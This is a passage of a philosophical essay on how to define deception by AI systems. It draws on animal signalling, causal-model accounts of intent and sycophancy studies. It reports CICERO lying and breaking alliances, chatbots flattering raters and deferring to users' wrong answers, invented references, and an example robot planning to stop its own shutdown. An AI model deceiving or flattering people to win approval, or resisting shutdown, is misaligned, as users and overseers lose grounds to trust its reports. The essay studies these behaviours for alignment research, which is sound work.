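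### Definitions without a benefit condition

Artiga and Paternotte think the benefit condition is a mistake because people sometimes tell lies that help the listener and harm the liar. They cite a study by Erat and Gneezy in which a fair number of participants told a lie that hurt them a little and helped someone else a lot. Such lies deceive people, so deception can't require that the deceiver gains. Artiga and Paternotte looked for natural examples in other species and found none, but they think it is enough that such cases could exist. They imagine a monkey that spots an unfamiliar predator and warns its group with the call for a different one. The group's escape isn't ideal but is better than staying put, and the caller makes itself easier to catch.

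Artiga and Paternotte propose that something is deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation (or of keeping someone from acquiring information) and actually does so. Their definition doesn't require the deceiver to benefit, though they don't deny that deceivers usually do. Biologists can still use benefit as a clue when they look for deception in the field.

Artiga and Paternotte define the function of a trait as the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only the pumping is its function. The *Photuris* flash exists because it made males take the sender for a *Photinus* female. A mistaken alarm call also misinforms everyone who hears it, but animals have alarm calls because the calls were right often enough. The function of a human lie comes from the liar's intention, so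 the same definition covers a lying politician and a firefly.

Artiga and Paternotte have since tied their account more closely to mimicry. In *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), they say that a deceptive trait works by partly copying something else, and that its function is to put the receiver in the same state as the original would, except that the state is now false. For example, a stick insect looks enough like a twig for a bird to register a twig. Deception on this account doesn't require signaling, since the twig being copied sends the bird no signal.

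Tarsney's definition requires neither function nor benefit. He calls a statement deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs about that question further from the ones she would endorse under "semi-ideal conditions". Under these conditions, she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it, given how hard the question is, but she need not think well.

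Suppose a customer gives a food supplement a 20% chance of working, and would give it 50% if she had read all the studies. An advertisement that lowers her estimate to 10% is deceptive. One that raises it to 90% is also deceptive, because it moves her from 30 points off to 40 points off. One that raises it to 60% isn't deceptive, even if the company wrote it without looking at any studies. An advertisement can also be deceptive without containing a false sentence. In one of Tarsney's examples, a car manufacturer mentions that its car won a safety award but leaves out that a rival won a more credible one.

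Tarsney compares the listener's beliefs with what she would endorse, not with the truth, because he doesn't want AI systems to mislead people for their own good. An AI that hid evidence about side effects so that people would correctly believe vaccines are safe might do well on a test of whether people's beliefs are true. But this also means his definition can go wrong when the listener would reason badly. By his definition, an AI deceives someone if it uses accurate statements to talk him out of a conspiracy theory he would still believe after reading everything about it.

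In principle, you can test for this kind of deception without a theory of what models want. You would measure what people believe at the start, what they believe after reading the model's output, and what they endorse after examining the evidence at length. Tarsney thinks doing this properly would take thousands of hours of work for even one model, so he suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements.

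### What does a model gain?

A *Photuris* female gets a meal. It is much less obvious what a chatbot gets when a student believes that her essay is good.

Kenton and colleagues suggest two answers. One is that a response benefits the model if it helps the model do better on its training objective, for example by earning a higher reward. Developers can check this, whereas biologists have to estimate fitness. The model doesn't need to feel anything when it is rewarded. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* says that things that get "rewarded" more happen more often, and that this is enough to shape how a system processes information.

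Tarsney finds this reading too narrow. A good reason to agree is that most people use a model after its training is over. If a student reads undeserved praise, believes it and closes the window, no reward reaches the model and nothing in it changes. Kenton and colleagues could reply that the student's response is of the kind that earned rewards in training, so it still serves the objective. This seems reasonable, but it relies on why the model came to behave this way rather than on what it gains now, which is close to Artiga and Paternotte's position.

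The other suggestion is to infer the model's objective from how it behaves in situations unlike its training. Researchers call this a mesa-objective, and it can differ from the objective the developers used. Tarsney objects that this brings back most of the difficulties of attributing preferences to an AI, which the functional definition was supposed to avoid. Dung's undemanding idea of a goal helps a little, since a goal only has to be useful for prediction. But suppose a model praises every essay. You can predict this by assuming that it aims to praise people or that it aims to win their approval. If it only aims to praise them, it succeeds as soon as it writes the praise, and the student's false belief doesn't benefit it. If it aims to win approval, her belief may benefit it. Both goals give the same predictions until you find a case where they would lead to different behavior, and the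 verdict on deception depends on which you pick.

Chen and colleagues' wording also allows for a third kind of benefit. They mention continued use and positive evaluations as gains, and these mostly go to the developer. If praise keeps a student subscribed, the company gets her money. You could treat the company and its model as one sender, as you might say a shop deceives its customers when its staff praise every coat. The company would then be a functional deceiver even if nobody there wanted anyone misled.

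The three readings of "benefit" can conflict. The flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update scored well on the training objective, which included users' thumbs-up clicks, but did badly on the nearest equivalent of biological fitness, which is whether a trait survives into later versions. Chen and colleagues would still count it as beneficial, because they accept short-term and long-term gains, direct and indirect. That range is so broad that it is hard to think of a popular falsehood that wouldn't qualify. The training objective is the best reading for most purposes, because developers can check it and would change it if they wanted the model to stop flattering users.

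### When is a false belief more than an accident?

A benefit can be a matter of luck. A model may invent a reference because it doesn't know a real one, and the user may be impressed and rate the answer highly. Chen and colleagues don't want to call this deception. They look for three signs that a falsehood is more than a lucky error:

- The model produces it more often when it pays more.
- It recurs in similar situations and gets stronger over time.
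- It makes a real difference to what the receiver believes and does and to what the model gains, as an experimenter could show by changing the signal.

For the invented references, you might compare users who reward a long bibliography with users who check every entry. If the model invents references equally often for both groups, it probably can't tell real references from false ones. If it invents them mainly for users who reward a long bibliography, and did so increasingly during training, Chen and colleagues would call that deception.

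They call a falsehood that passes these tests "strategic", which is misleading. The dog that whines to get into the garden would pass all three, although Smith and colleagues class its whining as conditioned deception. It whines more if whining gets it outside, it does so day after day, and its owner opens the door because he thinks it needs to relieve itself. Passing the tests shows that a behaviour has been beneficial, but not whether the animal or the model represents what anyone believes.

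Park and colleagues rely on patterns too. One of their examples is CICERO, an AI that Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. It went offline for ten minutes during a game, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This was plainly false, and it may have helped CICERO by making the player trust it as a human. But a single false excuse doesn't show a systematic pattern. The rest of CICERO's record is better evidence, since it includes repeated broken agreements and a plan, made with Germany, to attack England after promising to defend it.

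A falsehood can also be so regular that it stops misleading anyone. McWhirter, as discussed by Artiga and Paternotte, imagines a population in which every animal uses the same signal for two different situations. The signal always makes both situations seem more likely, though only one is real. Receivers have learned how everyone uses it, so McWhirter doesn't think anyone is deceived. He would call a signal deceptive only if the sender uses it differently from the rest of the population. If every chatbot called every essay "strong", students might similarly learn to read "strong" as "finished". They would then have no false beliefs, even though the chatbots would be systematically wrong about essays.

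Artiga and Paternotte object that McWhirter looks only at how animals use a signal at one moment. If a sudden mutation made some of them misuse it, he would have to call this deception from the start, as long as the senders gained and the receivers lost. Artiga and Paternotte call it a collective error, which becomes deception once the misuse persists because it misleads.

Asking why training kept the undeserved praise gives a more exact test than asking whether the praise regularly misleads people. Training plays the part of natural selection here. If raters approved of the answer because they believed the praise, their false belief helps to explain why the model still flatters people, and misleading them is part of the flattery's function. If raters saw through the praise and enjoyed it anyway, the false beliefs of later users are a regular effect that doesn't explain why the model flatters,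 just as the thumping of the heart doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

This distinction resembles the one between intending and foreseeing a false belief, but it depends on the model's training history. In one respect, that history is easier to investigate than the evolution of signals that deceive *Photinus* males, because experimenters can ask raters whether they believed an answer and check whether their approval depended on that belief.

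The test may apply to people too. Krstić argues in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whether or not the person intends it. On this view, if the habitual shop assistant kept up his compliments because customers believed them, he deceives those customers even though he isn't thinking about what they believe.

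### Honest mistakes

According to Artiga and Paternotte, the one test that every definition of deception has to pass is distinguishing deception from mere error. They call this the error condition. Searcy and Nowicki try to meet it by appealing to benefit, and Artiga and Paternotte by appealing to function. Thormann argues that Dung's and Tarsney's definitions fail it, although he grants that neither was meant as a full definition of deception.

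In his first case, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows the wrong date and she thinks it is Tuesday. She tells John to hurry because they have a seminar on Tuesdays. He laughs and says she must still be learning the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and John comes to think it is Tuesday too. Mary has made a mistake, and hardly anyone would say she deceived him. But she caused him to believe something false, and she did so because his believing it would stop him from mocking her, so she meets Dung's condition. She also meets Tarsney's, since John would have believed it was Monday if he had seen all the available information.

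Dung might reply that the falsity of John's belief didn't help Mary, since she would have gained just as much if it really had been Tuesday. But the same is true of most liars. A shop assistant who praises a tight coat gets his commission as long as the customer believes him, and he would be just as happy if the coat fitted. If deception requires the speaker to benefit from the falsity itself, he isn't a deceiver either.

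In Thormann's second case, a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that Unicode, the standard set of text characters, has a seahorse emoji. The model represents this claim as true, in the same way that it represents Paris as the capital of France. A user asks whether the emoji exists. The model says yes, and when she asks for a source, it links to a forum post, which convinces her. The answer is deceptive by Tarsney's definition because she would have known better under semi-ideal conditions. It also meets Dung's condition if the model has the goal of getting positive feedback and convincing people with sources serves that goal. Both can apply even though the model passed on a claim it represents as true.

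The other AI definitions, and Artiga and Paternotte's, give mixed results:

| Definition | Mary and John | The seahorse emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Deception, if avoiding mockery is a benefit | Deception, if convincing the user serves the training objective |
| Park and colleagues | Not deception, because it happens once | Probably deception, since they include models that repeat misconceptions |
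| Chen and colleagues | Not deception, because John ends up agreeing with what Mary believes | Not deception, if the model believes in the emoji |
| Artiga and Paternotte | Not deception, because Mary shows John the phone to inform him | Depends on why training favoured such answers |

Chen and colleagues classify both cases correctly, but only because their definition compares the receiver's belief with the sender's. Artiga and Paternotte's definition does nearly as well without mentioning the model's beliefs. If training favoured answers with sources because sources usually point to the truth, the seahorse answer is like a mistaken alarm call. It would be deceptive only if training had favoured sources because they persuade people of false claims.

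How serious the failures are depends on how strictly you read the error condition. If a definition only has to exclude some errors, Kenton and colleagues' definition meets the condition, because many of a model's mistakes gain it nothing. Thormann wants a definition to exclude most typical errors, which is harder. An assistant that learns from approval can gain from nearly any mistake the user doesn't notice, so the benefit condition excludes far fewer errors for it than for animals.

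Some researchers start with a broad category of deception and then divide it. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models*, a taxonomy, groups invented facts and sycophantic agreement with the strategic deception of evaluators, because all of them cause false beliefs. It then separates outputs that are by-products of training from outputs that the model selects as a means to an end. Tarsney would find this approach harder to adopt. He describes invented facts as a failure of capability that should become rarer as models improve, and deception as an alignment problem that should get worse. But an invented fact that convinces someone is usually deceptive by his own definition.

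According to Thormann, Dung concedes that in systems with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether the behaviour serves the system's goals. Mary has beliefs, so her case doesn't count against him. Thormann then argues that the same should apply to the model, even if it has only the thinner, belief-like states that Dung describes.

If that is right, you can't use a functional definition to avoid asking what a model believes, because you need the answer to know whether the definition applies. The definition is safest to use for models that have nothing like beliefs. But such a model can't make an honest mistake as Mary did, because it has no beliefs to be honest about. You can only ask whether training favoured its false answers because they misled people or for some other reason.

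## Can a causal model define intent without looking inside the system?

Causal-model definitions of deception still require intent, but they define it by what a system would do if its situation changed, rather than by its mental states. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them. So when she waters them, she intends to make them grow. You can work this out without a theory of Alice's mind, as long as you know what she would do if the growth were guaranteed.

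Chen and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* also grounds deception in "causal effects", but there the phrase refers to a signal's effects on the receiver. A causal-model definition further requires that those effects help explain why the sender gave the signal.

### Graphs of decisions

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. To describe an agent, researchers divide the variables into chance variables, which are determined by the world, decision variables, which the agent sets, and utility variables, which measure how well things turn out for the agent. The agent tries to maximize its average utility by choosing a policy, which is a rule for what to do given what it can observe. A graph with several agents is called a structural causal game.

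*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how often she clicks, which is the system's utility. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit her interests, and don't want it to polarise her in order to make her clicks more predictable. They have reason to worry, because one path in the causal graph runs from the posts through her opinions to her clicks.

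An intervention overrides the usual causes of a variable. For example, you could hold the user's opinions fixed no matter what she reads, and then ask which posts the system would choose. The definitions of belief and intent both depend on questions like this.

### The war game

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate definitions from earlier work by Ward and others and apply them to a simple game. A sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. A target sees this move but not the sender's strength, and decides whether to attack. The target does well if it attacks a weak sender or leaves a strong one alone. The sender gets 2 if the target doesn't attack. It also gets 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

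Suppose the sender always defends and the target attacks only a sender that retreats. Neither can do better by changing its own policy. A defence tells the target nothing, but 90% of senders are strong, so it is right to hold back. The sender's average utility depends on its policy as follows:

| Sender's policy | If strong | If weak | Average | Average if no attack is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
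| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Honest (defend if strong, retreat if weak) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Always retreat | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

On the definitions that Sahbane and colleagues use, an agent believes something if it acts as though it had observed that it was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false. An agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't mind switching to another policy once that outcome was guaranteed. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if:

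1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

A weak sender that defends meets the first condition because it gives up honesty to avoid an attack. The honest policy normally earns it 2.8, less than the 2.9 it earns by always defending. If the target were certain not to attack, the honest policy would earn more, 3.0 against 2.9. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the sender was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the sender was weak. It therefore falsely believes that the sender is strong.

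The third condition is that the sender doesn't believe the claim, which in this example is that it is strong. The sender knows that it is weak, but it defends whether it is weak or strong, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its strength and meets the condition. (The paper's last line on this example has "weak" where the condition needs "strong".) A sender can therefore meet the condition if its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the claim is true. This is closer to Carson's requirement than to the traditional one that the deceiver must disbelieve the claim.

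Whether you find intent also depends on which policy you compare the sender's with. Even if the sender were guaranteed not to be attacked, always retreating would earn only 2.1, so it would still rather defend. If always retreating were the only alternative, you couldn't conclude that the sender defends just to avoid an attack. The honest policy is a natural comparison for questions about deception, but someone has to choose it.

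These definitions are exact enough to program. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a check that tests the conditions in every possible setting of a game. They used it during training to reject deceptive policies, and the sender learned the best honest policy. They also tried cutting the link between the sender's move and the target's decision during training. That worked in the war game but failed in a second game, where the target had to guess a number and the sender's only job was to tell it the number, because cutting the link also kept the sender from informing the target. Both games are tiny, and checking every setting would soon become impractical in anything like a conversation.

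### Means and side effects

Ward and colleagues based their account of intention on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that you intend an outcome if you wouldn't have acted had your action made no difference to it. They apply this to the trolley problem, in which someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one man. The person doesn't intend the man's death, because they would have pulled the lever even if that had made no difference to whether he died. In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five, and only hitting the man stops the trolley. Pulling the lever is now pointless unless the trolley hits him, so the person does intend the trolley to hit him.

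Ward and colleagues' version compares the agent's policy $\pi$ with an alternative $\hat{\pi}$. Leaving out some detail, the agent intends the outcomes $Y$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The left side is the agent's average utility under its own policy. The right side is the average utility it would get from the alternative if $Y$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$. In the war game, the inequality is 2.9 ≤ 3.0.

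The set $Y$ must also contain no unnecessary outcomes. Suppose Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax bill, and none of these reasons would have been enough alone. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If all four outcomes were guaranteed, keeping her money would be just as attractive, but guaranteeing the first three would be enough, so she doesn't intend to join the mailing list.

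The definition also counts only the circumstances that are necessary. A strong sender in the war game is safe under either policy. Guaranteeing that the target won't attack a weak sender is enough to make honesty worth 3.0, so the sender intends to avoid an attack only when it is weak, which is also the only time it deceives anyone.

Under this definition, known side effects don't count as intended. Suppose Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire. If the insurer were going to pay anyway, he wouldn't. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. Necessary steps towards a goal are intended too, so if a robot fetching coffee has planned to get the beans and to stop anyone switching it off first, it intends both.

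The graph alone can sometimes rule out intent. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if some path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. No such path runs through Alice's car. Having such a path doesn't guarantee intent. For any graph with one, you can choose numbers that make the outcome intended, but other numbers may not.

Some lawyers would find this too lenient. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach always treats side effects as unintended. In his example, their definition implies that someone who bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it doesn't intend to kill the people aboard. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition has the same consequence. They say they are defining direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome, whereas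 the law also recognises indirect intent, which covers near-certain side effects.

### Inferring intent from behaviour

So far the graph has represented the world as the agent believes it to be, so you would have to look inside the system to draw it. In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. An accurate graph would treat the uncle and the pedestrian as one person, which might make it look as if Louis carried out his plan. In Louis's graph they are two people, and he didn't intend to hit either of them with the car.

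To get round this, Ward and colleagues define behavioural intention using a graph of the actual environment. An agent behaviourally intends an outcome if it changes its policy when you guarantee that outcome. The set of guaranteed outcomes must again contain nothing superfluous. You don't need to know the agent's utilities to apply this test. They prove that this definition agrees with the original if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention and departs from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility.

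The behavioural definition does exclude some systems that only look deceptive. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like a cover-up. But the coins would land the same way if the user were guaranteed never to find out, so the system doesn't intend to keep him ignorant.

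Ward and colleagues also apply the definition to an AI that had learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When researchers put it in front of the AI instead, the AI ignored it and kept going to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another AI, trained with coins in many places, did change course when the coin was in front of it, so Ward and colleagues say it intended to get the coin.

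Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4 by changing the prompt. A user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether he should chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told him to take the aspirin. Ward and colleagues count this as evidence that the first answer was intended to make him seek medical attention, since the advice changed once help was certain.

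The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that had only learned the standard advice for people who have called an ambulance and for people who haven't would give the same two answers. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely resemble a rational agent. They think GPT-4 comes close enough, because it adapts to new information in the prompt across many kinds of task.

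In another of their tests, they told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user said the word, and then stopped. In the control, the user said "apple" instead and GPT-4 kept hinting, so it wasn't just reacting to the mention of a fruit.

### How a changed prompt can mislead

A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, into English, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach him to make explosives, because it refused when he said he already knew how.

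Ward and colleagues offer two better explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, just as Louis didn't connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have recognised the explosive all along, but the explicit mention shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In both cases, the new sentence changed what the model believed or what it was trying to do, as well as guaranteeing an outcome.

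You would have the same problem if you tested a flattering model by telling it that you would approve of any answer. If it then criticised your essay, its earlier flattery might have been an attempt to win approval, which it no longer needed to do. But it might also have inferred that you wanted a frank opinion, as people who say this often do. If it kept flattering you, it might have a habit of flattery, or it might not have believed you. A prompt can change what a model appears to believe about its own situation, as Smith and colleagues found when they told Gemini that it was Qwen. Small changes of wording matter too. When Shkolnikov tested whether models are more willing to conceal something from a recipient who doesn't already know it, the size of the effect depended heavily on how he framed the question.

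The observer also needs roughly the right causal graph. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who turns on a stove to heat water. You can recognise her intention only if you both believe that the stove causes the water to heat. Giving a chatbot a causal graph assumes that it has reasonably stable beliefs about what causes what. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide some support for this. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. They conclude that highly capable models are usefully described as having beliefs. This doesn't establish intent, because a model could have stable beliefs without intending to change anyone else's.

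### A game with a rater

This made-up game applies the same definitions to training on approval. A rater asks a question and already has an answer in mind. Her view is false with probability 0.8, so she is an unusually bad judge. The model knows her view and either matches it or tells the truth. She always approves of an answer that matches her view, and approves of a correction with probability 0.4. The model earns 1 if she approves and 0 otherwise.

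A model that always matches her view earns 1. A truthful model earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, because she always approves of the truth when she is right, but only 40% of the time when she is wrong. If her approval were guaranteed, the truth would also earn 1, and the model would have no reason to prefer matching. So a model that matches in order to earn more intends to get her approval. Strictly, it intends this only when she is wrong and would have rejected a correction, because otherwise the truth would also have won her approval. This happens in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of conversations.

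Whether the model also intends her to believe something false depends on why she approves. Suppose first that she just likes people to agree with her. The answer may make her more confident in her mistaken belief, but her approval doesn't depend on what she believes afterwards. If her later belief were fixed as false whatever the model told her, a truthful answer would still score only 0.52, so the false belief is a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

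Now suppose the rater approves only of answers she believes are good work. A matching answer always convinces her that it is good, while a correction convinces her 40% of the time. Each policy earns the model the same reward as before. But if you made her believe that any answer was good, a truthful answer would earn a reward of 1. Her belief is now a means to her approval, and the model intends that belief. When her view is wrong, the matching answer is wrong too, so her belief that it is good work is false.

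| Model's policy | Normal earnings | Approval guaranteed | Belief fixed, if she approves of agreement | Belief fixed, if she approves of good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match her view | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tell the truth | 0.52 | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |

A record of answers and approvals would look the same in both cases. Only an experiment on raters' beliefs could tell them apart.

Real raters are presumably a mixture. If half approve of answers that agree with them and half approve of what they believe is good work, holding their beliefs fixed would raise the reward for truthful answers only to 0.76. The false belief would then be too small a reason for matching on its own, but it could still be one of several reasons, like Alice's tax bill. Under Ward and colleagues' full definition, the model would intend to cause the false belief in the raters whose approval depends on it.

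### A matcher that doesn't care about the truth

The three conditions that Sahbane and colleagues state require the sender to intend the receiver's decision, which here is the rater's approval. They don't require the sender to intend the false belief. The model can therefore count as deceiving other raters too, even though it intends the false belief only in the rater who approves of good work.

In the earlier example, the rater who likes agreement has a false view, and the model's answer matches it. The model intends her approval in the 48% of conversations where a correction would have lost it. She believes her view, assuming she would have rejected the answer if she had seen that the view was false. The model doesn't believe it, because it would have given her the same answer whether or not the view was true. All three conditions hold in those conversations, so the model deceives her,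 even though she held the false view before it answered.

This is odd, because Sahbane and colleagues start from Mahon's definition, which requires the deceiver to intend the false belief. In the war game, the difference between intending the belief and intending the decision doesn't matter. The target holds back only because of what it believes the sender to be, so a sender that intends the decision needs the belief that produces it. A rater, however, may approve of an answer for reasons unrelated to whether the model misleads her.

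An obvious repair would be to add the receiver's belief to the graph as a separate variable and require the sender to intend that belief. The AI model would then count as deceiving the rater who approves of good work but not the one who likes agreement. That seems closer to what most people mean by deception, but it makes the definition harder to apply, since you would have to measure what raters believe as well as what they approve of.

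### Adapting in the conversation or in training

All of these tests depend on whether a system would adapt. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A mouse that learns where the cheese usually is counts as one, because it would go the other way if you moved the cheese and it had a chance to find out.

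A thermostat is harder to classify. If you altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton, Kumar and colleagues say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy is fixed and generally isn't an agent by itself.

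This gives you two ways to test whether a chatbot matches your view in order to win approval. You can guarantee approval during a conversation and see whether the answer changes, or guarantee it throughout training and see whether the resulting model is different.

The tests may give different results for the model and for its training process. Suppose training has left a model with a fixed habit of agreeing. Telling it that you will approve of anything doesn't change its answers, so within the conversation it doesn't intend to get your approval. The training process, however, does adapt to approval. If raters had approved of every answer during training, all answers would have had the same score. In Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula, equal scores cancel out and the trained model behaves just like the starting model. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time before training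 would still do so 20% of the time, rather than 65%.

The shop assistant who compliments every customer is in the same position. He would praise your coat even if you had already paid for it. But if the shop had paid him a flat wage for twenty years, he might never have developed the habit.

GPT-4's weights didn't change between the two questions about aspirin, so Ward and colleagues' test concerns adaptation within a conversation. They treat a change in the answer as a change of policy, but say it is unclear how far these terms apply to language models. You could also say that GPT-4 applied the same policy to two different prompts. If a frozen policy can't adapt, as a stricter view holds, then only the training process could have had intentions, and changing the prompt wouldn't reveal them.

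The retraining test divides means from side effects in much the same place as Artiga and Paternotte's idea of function does. Retraining with raters whose beliefs were fixed would produce a different model only if the raters' approval had depended on those beliefs.

A reward model complicates this, because the language model is then trained on predicted approval and may never interact with a rater. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues discuss a similar case. Everitt and others had proposed that a recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing her opinions wouldn't change the prediction, so the system seemed to have no incentive to influence them. But if developers had fitted that model to the clicks of past users, it would already reflect how posts had influenced those people. If those people had responded differently, the predictions and the recommender's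 policy would have been different too. Similarly, if past raters approved of bad answers because they were fooled, a reward model fitted to their choices could reward the language model for fooling people.

Researchers disagree about how to classify Ward and others' original definition of deception. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) call it functional, because you can test it from behaviour without knowing about internal mental states. Tarsney calls it typical of the philosophical literature on human deception and says that it attributes beliefs and intentions to AI systems. The definition as Starace and colleagues state it requires the sender to cause the receiver's decision intentionally, which a purely functional definition wouldn't require.

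Starace and colleagues also think that the definition avoids hard cases, such as a sender who is indifferent to the truth, because the developer decides what an algorithm treats as true. That may hold for a character in a computer game, but nobody decides whether a chatbot trained on approval will keep track of whether its user's opinions are true. Tarsney's label fits if the definition requires the chatbot to adapt during the conversation, since its answer must then depend on what it expects the answer to achieve. If the definition requires only that training would have produced a different chatbot, Starace and colleagues' label fits better, and even a chatbot with a fixed habit of agreeing could meet the definition.

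## Is it deception when a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion?

Suppose a user says he thinks, but isn't sure, that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The model agrees, even though it answers "Canberra" when the question comes without a suggested answer. Whether it has deceived him depends largely on what he believes afterwards and on whether the model still believed his answer was wrong when it agreed. Researchers have some evidence about the user's beliefs but disagree about the model's.

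The political case is also harder to call deception, because a user who mentions her job, age and home town and then hears a matching opinion on taxes may not end up believing anything false.

### Early experiments on opinion matching

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models short biographies of invented users, followed by political questions that the biographies didn't answer. According to Park and colleagues, the models tended to voice the opinion you would expect from someone with that background. For example, they tended to support gun control if the user was a Democrat. Larger models did this more, but additional reinforcement learning didn't increase it. Park and colleagues therefore suggest that the behavior may be a sophisticated kind of imitation.

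A year later, Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants on questions of fact. When the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is [wrong answer] but I'm really not sure"), accuracy fell by up to 27%. It fell most for Llama 2 and least for GPT-4. When the user merely objected ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

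Those assistants are long out of date, but newer ones still defer to users. In tests that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad reported in October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned its own answer and adopted the user's in 78% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 21%. Half of the users' suggestions were correct, so in some of these cases the model was accepting a good correction.

### Does the user end up with a false belief?

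The user was already wrong about Sydney but unsure, and the model's agreement may make him certain. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. In another, on personal conflicts, sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were in the right. If agreement has the same effect on factual mistakes, it meets Mahon's looser wording, under which making someone less likely to give up a false belief may be enough for deception.

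Agreement can also give the user a new false belief, that the model reached the same opinion independently. If you ask a friend whether Australia's capital is Sydney and she says yes, you assume she already thought so. The user may likewise take the model's answer for a second opinion, even though the model would have answered Canberra if he hadn't mentioned Sydney. In the research on personal conflicts, participants trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased, which is some evidence that people make this assumption.

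So the false-belief condition is fairly easy to meet in the factual case, even if we require a deceiver to cause a new belief. The condition about the model's own belief is much harder to meet.

### Does the model still disagree?

Researchers usually show that a model "knows" the right answer by asking it the question neutrally. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) count agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer when the prompt contains no claim. Without this rule, they would confuse sycophancy with ignorance.

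But a neutral prompt only shows what the model says in a different conversation. People often know something and fail to use it. If you ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two even though they know it was Noah's ark, and they aren't deceiving you. Sharma and colleagues found something similar when they tested assistants on 15 famous poems. Assistants that could name the right poet often went along with a user who named the wrong one, and discussed John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath.

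*BrokenMath* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to prove false theorems, also checks whether they believe those theorems. When researchers asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each theorem, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. This shows that the side the model argues depends on the prompt, but a model with no opinion about the theorem would behave the same way. The result is therefore better evidence that the model meets Carson's condition for deception, not believing the claim, than that it meets the traditional one, believing the claim is false.

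You probably have to look inside a model to learn whether it disagrees with a claim it accepts. Vennemeyer and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3-30B on simple arithmetic. From its middle layers, they could tell agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one almost perfectly (a score above 0.97, where 0.5 is chance). So the model's internal state differs between accepting 18 − 12 = 5 and accepting 18 − 12 = 6. When they shifted the model's activity in the direction typical of false agreement, it accepted more false claims and about as many true ones as before.

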